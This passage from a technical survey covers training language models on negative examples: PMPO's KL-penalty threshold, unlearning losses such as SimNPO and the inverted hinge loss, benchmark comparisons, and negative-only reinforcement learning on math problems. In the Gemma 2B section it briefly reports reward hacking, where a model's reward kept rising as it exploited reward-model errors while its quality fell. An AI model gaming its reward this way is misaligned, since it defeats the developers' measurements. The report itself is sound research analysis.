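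With a larger β, the bad answer keeps some of its probability, but repeating the procedure lowers it further. If the model trained with β = 2 becomes the new reference model, the next optimum gives the bad answer a probability of 0.06, and the one after that 0.03.

When β is below 1, the bad answer's coefficient is negative, so the objective keeps rising as that answer's probability falls, and training never converges. With β = 0.5, gradient steps on the logits would move the probabilities of the two good answers towards a ratio of 2 to 1 while lowering the bad answer's probability indefinitely, as GA does.

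When the current and reference models are identical, the KL anchor has no gradient, so the first step is an ordinary GA step and favors the most likely alternative. The anchor can correct overshooting in later steps. Suppose training has overshot to probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for the three answers. With β = 1, the next step changes their logits by −0.06, +0.10 and −0.04 times the step size. This lowers the first answer's probability and raises the second's, which NPO's fading weight could never do.

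The penalty preserves every answer not marked as a failure. If the first answer were also bad but had no label, its probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. On the hard problems that partly motivated the method, where every sampled attempt fails, training also moves probability to untried answers in the proportions the reference model gives them. This doesn't favor correct answers over other untried ones, and if the reference model can't succeed at all, Z is zero and the target doesn't exist.

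### A threshold that depends on the failure rate

The safe value of β changes with the way the negative term is averaged. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write their final objective with an average over rejected responses only. In the example, every rejected response is the third answer, so the push against it has a weight of 1 instead of 0.2. The objective becomes

0.5β · log π₁ + 0.3β · log π₂ + (0.2β − 1) · log π₃

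Now β must be at least 5. At β = 5 the optimum is again 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and at β = 10 it is 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. This version has no optimum at β = 2, which was safe when counting over all samples.

For failures that are clearly bad, the threshold is one divided by the reference model's failure rate, so it is 2 if half the responses fail and 100 if one in a hundred does. Abdolmaleki and colleagues include this factor for each prompt in their derivation, and they observe that the KL penalty should be weaker when most responses fail and stronger when few do. For simplicity, they then replace the factor with one value of β for all prompts. A value that works on prompts where the model often fails may therefore be too small on prompts where it rarely fails.

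This is a problem for developers who have a fixed set of harmful replies collected elsewhere, because they don't know how often the reference model would have produced those replies, and so don't know how large β needs to be. Counting over all samples avoids the problem, but it requires sampling from the reference model and judging each sample.

### Simulated bodies and a robot arm

Most of the experiments are on control tasks, where a network chooses movements instead of words. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a humanoid figure stand, walk or run, the network proposed four actions for each situation. A second network, trained alongside it, estimated the reward for each action. The two actions with the highest estimates counted as accepted and the other two as rejected.

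Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained on the accepted actions, the rejected actions or both, and tried five values of β from 0 to 2. With rejected actions alone, learning worked well only when β was above 1, and it could quickly collapse without the KL term. With accepted actions alone, β hardly mattered. With equal weight on both, the best results generally required β above 0.5.

This pattern matches the theory if the average is over all samples. When rejected responses are weighted by 1 − α and accepted ones by α, the threshold is 1 − α, which is 1 for rejections alone and 0.5 for an equal mix. Averaging over only the rejected actions would double both thresholds, because half the actions were rejected.

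The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn from rejections, but its labels are more informative than a typical complaint about a bad answer. An action was rejected because two others scored higher, so each rejection reflects a comparison. The reference model was also updated at regular intervals. Each round discarded the worse half of the model's current actions, and the next round started from the result. This process can lead to good behavior even though no accepted action enters the loss.

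In the robot experiment, the task was to stack colored blocks with a simulated arm, using camera images. The fixed dataset contained 140,000 recorded attempts, with at most one label per situation. A value network trained on all the attempts labeled each action in the first 40,000 as better or worse than expected. Imitation of all 140,000 attempts replaced the KL penalty.

| Training | Average reward |
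|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| Imitation, accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

Adding rejections to imitation more than tripled the reward, while adding accepted actions made almost no difference. Imitation alone copied the bad attempts along with the good ones, and the rejections counteracted much of what was learned from the bad ones. The first 40,000 attempts contained too few accepted actions to have much effect on their own.

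Rejections alone didn't produce the 77, since the imitation data also gave the model successful attempts to copy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it might be weaker in more natural settings. But the result shows that negative labels can be far more useful than positive ones when the anchor already contains plenty of good behavior mixed with bad.

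### Gemma 2B

In their language experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two were labeled accepted and the bottom two rejected. Training lasted about 4,000 steps of 128 prompts each.

Training on rejected responses alone increased the model's reward when β exceeded 1 − α, which was 1 in this case. Training was unstable at lower values of β. Training on accepted responses alone was stable at any β. Using both was faster than using either alone and was competitive with DPO.

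GPT-4 also compared the trained models with the original Gemma on new prompts and favored the trained models. The version that used both signals later got worse on this test, even as its reward kept improving. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model.

These runs come closer to strict negative-only training of a language model than D2O did, because the loss contains only rejected responses and the reference model's predictions. But the feedback behind them was less purely negative, because the reward model had learned from human comparisons between responses, and the ranking rejected two responses out of four even if all four were good. The evaluations measured reward and general preference, so they don't show whether the method would stop a model from giving harmful answers.

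### Why the KL term must be exact

Abdolmaleki and colleagues name the need for a good estimate of the KL divergence as a limitation of their method. The three answers show what can go wrong. Suppose a batch contains two samples, one of the first answer and one of the third, and that training estimates the KL divergence from these samples alone. With β = 2, the objective for the batch is, apart from a constant,

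log π₁ + ½ · log π₃

Its optimum is 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The second answer was good but happened not to be sampled, so its probability falls to 0, and the bad answer becomes more likely than before. If the batch contained only the bad answer, training with β = 2 would imitate it. These errors average out over many samples, but with few they can overwhelm the signal from the labels.

A language model makes a better estimate possible because it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At each position in a sampled response, PMPO compares the full distributions of the two models:

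Σ π_ref(v) · [log π_ref(v) − log π(v)], summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

It then adds the results for all positions. This protects every possible next token, whether or not it was sampled. Only the preceding text depends on sampling, because summing over every possible response is infeasible. The estimate is therefore exact at each position and unbiased for the whole response, as long as the responses come from the reference model.

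The calculation requires the reference model's full predictions at every position, not just the probabilities of the tokens that appeared. The robot dataset included no such predictions, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues had to approximate the penalty from its 140,000 recorded attempts.

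## Bounded losses after negative preference optimization

PMPO uses the reference model to preserve good answers, while NPO uses it only to set how strongly a bad response is penalized, by comparing the response's current likelihood with its likelihood before training. From late 2024, other researchers replaced that comparison, limited the penalty to particular words, or specified what the model should write instead. Nearly all of this work is on unlearning, so the negative examples are again mostly texts to forget rather than harmful replies.

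### Dropping the reference model

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO allocates its updates poorly, because its gradient shrinks once a response has become much less likely than it was under the reference model, however likely it was to begin with. Suppose the gradient becomes small when a typical token has fallen to 37% of its original probability. A token that started at 0.95 is then still at 0.35, while one that started at 0.50 is at 0.19. The model is therefore most likely to keep giving the answers it had memorized best. Fan and colleagues found that NPO's forget quality was close to zero on strongly memorized answers.

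Response length also matters because NPO sums the gradients of all the tokens in a response. At the start of training, a 100-token answer therefore contributes ten times as many token gradients as a 10-token answer. When Fan and colleagues split the 5% forget set of TOFU by length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. This difference is smaller than it looks because forget quality is a p-value. With 100 questions in each half, the two scores correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions.

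They also blame NPO's GA-like start for a larger early loss of utility than with their own method, SimNPO.

SimNPO borrows from a variant of DPO that has no reference model. Its loss on a response of |y| tokens is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + p̄^β), where p̄ = π(y|x)^(1/|y|)

The quantity p̄ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. (The full formula includes a margin, which Fan and colleagues usually set to zero because a larger one can make utility fall faster.) The loss can't go below zero, and its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by

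(1/|y|) · 2p̄^β / (1 + p̄^β)

Dividing by |y| stops long answers from dominating. The other factor depends on how likely the answer is now rather than on how far its likelihood has fallen. With β = 2, this factor is 0.95 when p̄ is 0.95, 0.40 when p̄ is 0.5 and 0.02 when p̄ is 0.1, so well-memorized answers get the strongest push from the first step. Like NPO's weight, the factor shrinks without reaching zero.

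A small controlled experiment supports the diagnosis. Fan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on random sequences built from ten symbols. The sequences formed three groups, one to keep and two to forget, and each group mostly used its own three symbols. When one forget group had 5-symbol sequences and the other groups had 20-symbol ones, NPO damaged the retained group more than SimNPO did for the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences. When they left one forget group out of the original training, so that the model hadn't memorized it, NPO treated the two forget groups less evenly than SimNPO did.

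SimNPO's gains over NPO varied by benchmark. On TOFU's 5% task, it raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, which corresponds to a drop in the widest gap from roughly 0.065 to 0.045. Utility rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, and overlap with correct answers about retained authors rose from 0.47 to 0.54, still far below the original model's 0.98. The improvement was much larger on MUSE's Harry Potter task, where the score for retained facts rose from 23.7 to 48.3, compared with 74.5 for a retrained model. But SimNPO removed too much, since its score for facts from the forgotten books fell to 0, while the retrained model scored 28.9.

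The anchor in these experiments is a retain loss. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective. That is true of the formula, but Fan and colleagues tested it with a retain loss. When Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, 2025) ran SimNPO on MUSE without retained data, the scores for retained facts fell to 0.0 on news and 1.2 on books.

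### Penalizing only the words that carry the content

SimNPO still applies a single weight to a whole response. Suppose a model should forget an author's birthplace, and the forget set contains the answer "She was born in Lagos". Suppose also that each word is one token with a probability of 0.90. The table shows two ways of making the sentence 85 times less likely.

| | She | was | born | in | Lagos | Whole sentence |
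|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Every word lowered | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Only "Lagos" lowered | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The NPO and SimNPO losses are the same for both outcomes because they depend only on the likelihood of the whole sentence. A gradient step on the logits leads toward the first outcome, since it lowers the logits of all five words equally. That outcome is worse because the model now assigns less probability to "was" and "in", which are needed to state every other author's birthplace, and because it still completes "She was born in" with "Lagos" more than a third of the time.

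He and Glass had the same problem in 2019 and exempted seven common words by hand. Zhou and colleagues use a second model to separate "unwanted" words from "general" ones. For short answers, GPT-4o marks the unwanted words. Whole books are too long for GPT-4o, so they use DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks. They hide one word at a time, and the word counts as general if DistilBERT guesses it correctly. It would probably guess "was" and "in" but not "Lagos".

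Choosing the right words turned out not to be enough. In Zhou and colleagues' TOFU experiment, NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and restricting its penalty to the unwanted words still left a 74% decline. The model became worse at predicting the general words even though nothing penalized them, presumably because all the words depend on the same parameters. They therefore added ordinary likelihood training on the general words, which slowed the decline. They also replaced the NPO term with a loss on logits:

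L = (2/β) · log(1 + exp(β·d))

Here d is the average change in the unwanted words' logits since the start of training. This loss is also bounded below by zero, and its gradient shrinks as those logits fall. Because it uses logits instead of probabilities, it doesn't directly raise any other token's logit. Applied to the logits in the earlier example, it would lower Sydney's probability and keep the other three towns in their original proportions, which is the distribution that targeted negative training aims for.

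The guarantee is weaker in a real network. Only differences between logits affect the output, so a model could reduce this loss by lowering every logit at a position equally, without forgetting anything. Shared parameters also spread the change to related tokens. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that the full method changed the model's predictions less than NPO with the same word labels and likelihood training did, on both the forget and retain sets.

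On Llama 2, forget quality stayed above 0.9 when the model had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Utility was over 85% for the two smaller sets and 70% for the largest, apparently as a share of its starting value. These comparisons seem to have used no retain loss for any method, which puts NPO at a disadvantage. In Fan and colleagues' tests, models trained with NPO and a retain loss kept most of their utility.

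The general words in the forget set serve as an anchor, but they couldn't replace retained data on the larger MUSE tasks. Without retained data, the token-selective method scored 0 on retained facts for both news and books, as GA and NPO did. The method also needs more than negative labels, because a person or model has to mark individual words, and the general words then become positive examples.

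### Moving probability to the nearest rival

A penalty on "Lagos" doesn't determine which city the model names instead. The inverted hinge loss, which Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, proposed as a replacement for GA, settles this by promoting the most likely other token. If the unwanted token has probability p and its strongest rival has probability q, the loss is

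L = 1 + p − q

It always lies between 0 and 2. A step of size 1 on the logits changes them as follows:

- unwanted token: −p·(1 − p + q)
- strongest rival: +q·(1 + p − q)
- any other token, with probability s: +s·(p − q)

The last case in the paper appears to contain a stray term, so the version here is derived by differentiating the loss. Lowering p instead of log p multiplies the GA gradient by p, so the push on the unwanted token weakens as the token becomes less probable. Other tokens gain a little while the unwanted token is more probable than its rival, and lose once the rival is more probable.

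Five steps against Sydney show what this does to the alternatives:

| Next token | Start | GA | Unlikelihood | Inverted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Melbourne gains more probability than it does under the unlikelihood loss, and Canberra, the right answer, loses half of its probability. This happens because the loss reaches zero only when the rival has a probability of 1. The approach suits memorized passages, where the runner-up is usually another grammatical continuation. It works poorly for facts and harmful replies, because it makes the model confident in an answer that nobody has checked. The CRINGE loss carries a similar risk but spreads it across the top five tokens by drawing one of them at random.

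Cha and colleagues tested the loss on Jang and colleagues' task of removing 32 memorized passages from GPT-Neo, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. The table shows perplexity on a broad collection of text.

| Parameters | Before | GA | GA and retain loss | Inverted hinge and retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 | 18.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
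| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 10.7 |

The last two columns differ only in the forgetting term, so comparing them is a fair test of that term. The inverted hinge loss prevented nearly all the damage in the smallest and largest models and made no real difference in the middle one. This loss doesn't use a reference model, but all these runs used the Wikipedia text as an anchor, so they don't show that the bound alone is sufficient.

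To save computation, Cha and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters, with about 1% as many parameters as the model). With these adapters, the gentler push of the inverted hinge loss sometimes failed to remove the passages within 20 training passes. Starting the adapters from the weights that mattered more for the forgotten text than for the retained text sped up the forgetting. On TOFU, this faster version sometimes forgot too much, which made the forgotten authors stand out again.

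### Supplying a template answer

Retained data may be hard to obtain, and a reference model takes up memory during training. FLAT (Forget data only Loss AdjustmenT), a method from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, uses neither. For each answer to forget, it adds a template answer to the same question, such as "I don't know" or an unrelated reply written by another model. Training then increases a measure of the difference between the two answers. In one version, the loss is

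L = ½ · tanh(P_f) − ½ · tanh(P_e)

where P_f is the average probability of the tokens in the forgotten answer and P_e is the same average for the template. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the loss stays between about −0.38 and 0.38. Since the formula uses probabilities and not their logarithms, the push on each forgotten token fades as that token becomes rare, as it does with the inverted hinge loss. DPO on the same pairs would instead add up log-probabilities and compare them with a reference model.

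Wang and colleagues report better forgetting than existing methods, with little loss of utility, on Harry Potter text, news articles and TOFU. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, their estimate of the difference becomes more accurate as the number of forget examples grows. The theorem concerns that estimate, so it doesn't bound how much the model can lose on other prompts.

"Only forget data" means that the method needs no retained text. The method still isn't negative-only, because the template answer is a positive example. That answer is also the only anchor, and it covers only the forgotten questions, so answers to other questions may change. In earlier TOFU experiments, models trained to say "I don't know" about some authors began to say it in reply to commonsense questions.

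*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, says several such methods were motivated by the same problem with GA, that it doesn't tell the model what to output after unlearning. The methods differ in the target they supply. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains toward a fixed target text with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that is bounded above as well as below and has smaller gradients. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) pushes all the logits toward the same value, which makes every token equally likely. This keeps any wrong answer from gaining at the expense of a right one, but a model that reached this target would write random tokens, which a model doesn't do when asked about something it never learned. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes smooth gradient ascent, which trains on forget data together with normal text written by the model, similar to the self-generated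 answers in D2O.

### Comparisons under one protocol

Most of the results so far come from the people who proposed each method. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods on TOFU's 10% task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave each method 27 tuning trials and combined it with a term for retained data. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its forgetting, privacy (how closely tests for traces of the forgotten text match the results for a retrained model) and utility scores.

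| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GA and retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the text to be forgotten, and UNDIAL trains the model to match its original predictions but with the unwanted token's logit lowered.

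SimNPO's first place is evidence in its favor, because it came closest to the retrained model without losing utility. But the ranking depends almost entirely on the privacy score. Without it, the harmonic mean is 0.48 for SimNPO, 0.68 for NPO and 0.87 for GA with a retain loss, which would put the crudest method first. The retrained model would score only 0.47, so a ranking without privacy favors methods that forget too much. Dorna and colleagues didn't use privacy to choose each method's settings, since measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have. They also found that other ways of combining the scores produced very different rankings.

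Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, found a different ranking for models that take both images and text. They made two such models forget invented people, comparing GA, GA with retained data, a KL penalty, NPO and a simple instruction not to reveal private details. The two GA methods usually produced the most forgetting. NPO and the KL penalty rarely ranked first on either forgetting or utility, but they avoided severe damage. The study counted lower accuracy on the forgotten people as better forgetting, which favors methods that overshoot.

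The same method can give opposite results on the same benchmark. Zhou and colleagues reran NPO and SimNPO on the MUSE news task with a retain loss, as Fan and colleagues had done. The best privacy score is zero. A negative score means the model forgot too little, and a positive score means it forgot too much.

| Training | Verbatim recall | Forgotten facts | Retained facts | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
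| Retrained model (Fan and colleagues) | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 0 |
| NPO (Fan and colleagues) | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 108.9 |
| SimNPO (Fan and colleagues) | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 72.9 |
| NPO (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.0 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 109.6 |
| SimNPO (Zhou and colleagues) | 35.3 | 53.0 | 45.8 | −97.2 |
| Token-selective (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.4 | 54.7 | 43.7 | −6.1 |

In Fan and colleagues' runs, SimNPO removed more facts than NPO, but in the rerun it removed fewer and left the privacy score almost unchanged from its value before unlearning (−99.8). Differences in tuning are a likely cause. The token-selective method had by far the best privacy score but left most of the targeted knowledge in place, compared with the model's score of 63.7 on those facts before unlearning.

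The rankings therefore vary between benchmarks, and even between laboratories. Two broader patterns are more stable. GA tends to forget far more than a retrained model would, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests on MUSE, all of these losses destroyed the knowledge the model was meant to keep unless training also used retained data.

### Suppressed knowledge can return

All these tests measure a model right after unlearning. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning can restore the forgotten knowledge, even when the new task is unrelated. Since unrelated training data contain none of the forgotten facts, any that return must still have been stored in the model's parameters. The paper proposes a training method that resists this recovery better than NPO and RMU.

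Fine-tuning on the forgotten text is a less clear test, because any model can learn facts it is shown. Dorna and colleagues therefore used a model retrained without that text as a control. They divided the retrained model's gain from fine-tuning by the unlearned model's gain, so a score of 0.5 means the unlearned model gained twice as much. Averaged over many unlearned models, the score was 0.48 when they measured the wording of answers and 0.43 when they used the truth ratio. A model that has lost a fact shouldn't relearn it faster than a model that never had it. The result depends on the measure, though. When they used the probability of a reworded answer, the score was 0.98, meaning the gains were almost equal.

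Fan and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a fifth of TOFU's 5% forget set. Forget quality declined for both methods, but more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO's forgetting was especially fragile when the retraining used the shortest answers, which fits their claim that NPO does too little to unlearn short answers.

Each of these losses falls when a particular output becomes less likely, whether the model has lost the underlying fact or only stopped stating it. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording the questions raised an unlearned model's score tenfold, which also suggests that the fact remained. "Suppression" is therefore a more accurate word than "removal" for what these experiments have demonstrated. Suppression may be enough to stop harmful replies from a model that nobody will train further, but it gives much less assurance about a model with public weights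 or one that its developer plans to keep fine-tuning.

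## Penalizing only wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Unlearning methods train on a fixed list of texts, so they can keep lowering the likelihood of responses the model no longer produces. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead takes its bad examples from the current model's attempts at a problem. Standard RLVR raises the likelihood of correct attempts (reward +1) and lowers the likelihood of wrong ones (reward −1).

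Researchers disagreed about how much the wrong attempts contribute. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) lists conflicting conjectures, including that training should discard them and that lowering their probability speeds up learning. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training some models only on correct attempts and others only on wrong ones.

### Rewards and penalties trained separately

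For a problem x, they write the RLVR loss as two sums over possible responses:

L = −Σ π(y|x) over right responses + Σ π(y|x) over wrong responses

Training on the first sum alone is positive sample reinforcement (PSR), and training on the second alone is negative sample reinforcement (NSR). The NSR runs discarded every correct attempt. They used no retained text or KL penalty, only the very small bonus for spread-out predictions that every method in the comparison received.

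Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each batch contained 1,024 problems with eight attempts at each.

They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Making only k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they made n attempts, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

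1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With one correct attempt out of four, for example, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all, given many tries.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each attempt against the average of the other attempts at the same problem. GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO) use both right and wrong attempts.

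| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewards only (PSR) | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only (NSR) | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone came within a point of PPO at one attempt (k = 1). Its advantage over the untrained model shrank from 12.5 points at k = 1 to 1.7 at k = 8 and nothing at k = 256. The model therefore became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but it didn't solve a larger share of problems within 256 attempts. Training with rewards alone left the model behind the untrained one from k = 4 onwards. The AIME figures for Pass@256 are less informative because the competition has only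 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 is two problems.

Rewards alone quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its predictions, while penalties alone kept entropy close to its original level. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes the loss of entropy in RLVR mainly to tokens rewarded during training.

The method in the last row of the table multiplies the reward term by 0.1 and keeps the penalties at full strength. Zhu and colleagues call it Weighted-REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type. It matched or beat penalties alone at almost every k on MATH and at every k on AIME.

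Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Training with penalties alone raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, about the same as GRPO (93.9) and the original model with the mode on (94.5). Training with rewards alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

### How sampling weakens the push

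The NSR loss adds up probabilities, whereas GA lowers their logarithms. As with the inverted hinge loss, this multiplies the GA gradient by the probability:

∇ Σ π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x), summed over wrong responses

A wrong response with a probability of one in a million therefore contributes almost nothing. Summing over every wrong response is infeasible, but the right-hand side is also an average over responses sampled from the model, to which only the wrong ones contribute. Because sampling produces each response with probability π(y|x), plain GA steps on freshly sampled failures have, on average, the same effect as lowering the probabilities themselves. The factor π(y|x) determines how often a response is pushed down, without weakening each push.

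This affects how to read the token-level analysis in the paper. For a token of probability p in a wrong response, Zhu and colleagues give these changes to the logits:

- the sampled token: −p·(1 − p)
- any other token, with probability s: +s·p

These changes, which are the GA changes multiplied by p, come from a simplified loss that averages the probabilities of the tokens in a sampled response. The loss used in the actual training runs divides each token's probability by its value at the time of sampling, and the gradient of that ratio initially equals the GA gradient. A wrong token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets a push of 0.95 when sampled, about twenty times what the simplified formula gives. Rare tokens are protected because the model seldom samples them.

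The training runs also used clipping, which removes a token's contribution to the gradient once its probability has fallen by 20% since the model sampled the response. This limits how much one batch can directly lower a token's probability, but later batches can lower it again.

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why NSR preserves what the model knows:

1. When a token is almost certain, 1 − p is close to zero, so the common words and grammar in a wrong solution hardly change.
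2. The other tokens gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so the replacements are ones the model already rated as likely.
3. Updates on a problem stop once the model no longer gets it wrong.

GA on a fixed dataset has the same 1 − p factor as NSR and redistributes probability in the same way, yet it often wrecks the model. The factor also protects confident mistakes as much as good grammar. NSR differs from GA on fixed data only in that its updates stop once the model no longer produces the wrong answers. If Yao and colleagues had penalized fresh samples instead of recorded harmful replies, the recorded replies would soon have stopped appearing, and the updates against them would have ended.

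Sampling also reveals new faults, as in the iterated version of CRINGE. If a penalty shifts probability to another wrong answer, the model starts producing that answer, and training then penalizes it.

### What the checker contributes

Sampling fresh answers isn't enough to lead the model to the right one. The table shows the same four completions of "The capital of Australia is" as before. The GA column repeats the earlier result for five steps against a fixed example of Sydney. The other two columns show the results of five steps of size 1, each averaged over many answers sampled from the current model. They differ only in which answers the checker rejects.

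| Next token | Start | GA on a fixed example | Sampled answers, only Sydney rejected | Sampled answers, every wrong town rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Melbourne | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Sampling makes Sydney's probability fall more slowly and keeps Canberra's from falling. But if the checker rejects only Sydney, most of the probability still goes to Melbourne. Canberra becomes the most likely answer only when the checker rejects every wrong town.

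This is because a complete checker sorts all responses into right and wrong, whose probabilities must sum to one:

Σ π(y|x) over wrong responses = 1 − Σ π(y|x) over right responses

Lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same as raising the total probability of right answers. The PSR and NSR losses therefore differ only by a constant, and their gradients are the same on average. In NSR, the absence of a penalty carries the same information as a reward. This isn't true of user complaints, since a response that nobody has complained about may still be bad.

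The two methods give different results in practice because eight attempts are a tiny sample of the possible solutions. (Clipping and averaging over tokens also make the equality inexact.) If all eight attempts are correct, rewards still make the sampled solutions more likely at the expense of other correct ones, while penalties have no effect. This may be why rewards alone narrowed the model's output on MATH, where the original model got 63% of attempts right.

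If the model fails a problem every time, rewards have no effect, but each penalty still changes the model. When right answers have almost no probability, the total probability of wrong answers stays near one however it is spread among them, so the average gradient is close to zero and the updates mostly reflect which answers happened to be sampled. Penalties alone should therefore work best for a model that is often right, and should be least useful and least stable where most attempts fail.

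### Unfamiliar tasks and other models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on both kinds of task in *Mirage or Method?*, using a general Qwen model and a Llama model. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops problems on which every attempt had the same result. MATH500 is a selection of MATH problems, SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles, and the Operation test requires models to apply newly defined rules. The last column shows results from training with both rewards and penalties, assigned at random.

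| Model and test | Before | Both signals | Penalties only | Rewards only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

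Penalties alone gave Qwen 92% of the full gain on MATH500 but improved neither model on SynLogic, where almost every first attempt failed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already does well on the task. Llama's result on MATH500 is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. They class MATH500 as unfamiliar to Llama, yet penalties gave it 72% of the full gain, slightly more than rewards did.

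The random column weakens the evidence from Qwen. Random rewards, which carry no information, produced more than half of Qwen's gain from penalties on MATH500, and they did better than penalties for Llama on the Operation test. Qwen may also have been trained on some of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that this leakage doesn't explain the gains, because random rewards also helped on the Operation test, where the researchers found no sign of leakage. Either way, improvement on a task the model could already do is weak evidence of how much it learned from its mistakes.

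The SynLogic failure may also be partly due to how the experiment scaled the penalties. Wu and colleagues appear to have kept DAPO's normalization, which scores each attempt relative to its group. When one attempt in eight is right, this kind of normalization gives the right attempt a weight of 2.47 and each wrong one −0.35. When all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Zhu and colleagues switched normalization off for NSR and gave every wrong attempt a weight of −1. The SynLogic runs therefore penalized failures on hard problems much more gently, and they don't show what full-strength penalties would have done.

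### Harder problems and longer training

Zhu and colleagues report in their appendix that performance declines noticeably if NSR continues for hundreds of steps. Performance didn't decline this way with Weighted-REINFORCE, so they suggest that stable training may need some positive reinforcement and that NSR could serve as a warm-up before ordinary RLVR. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and used only right-or-wrong rewards.

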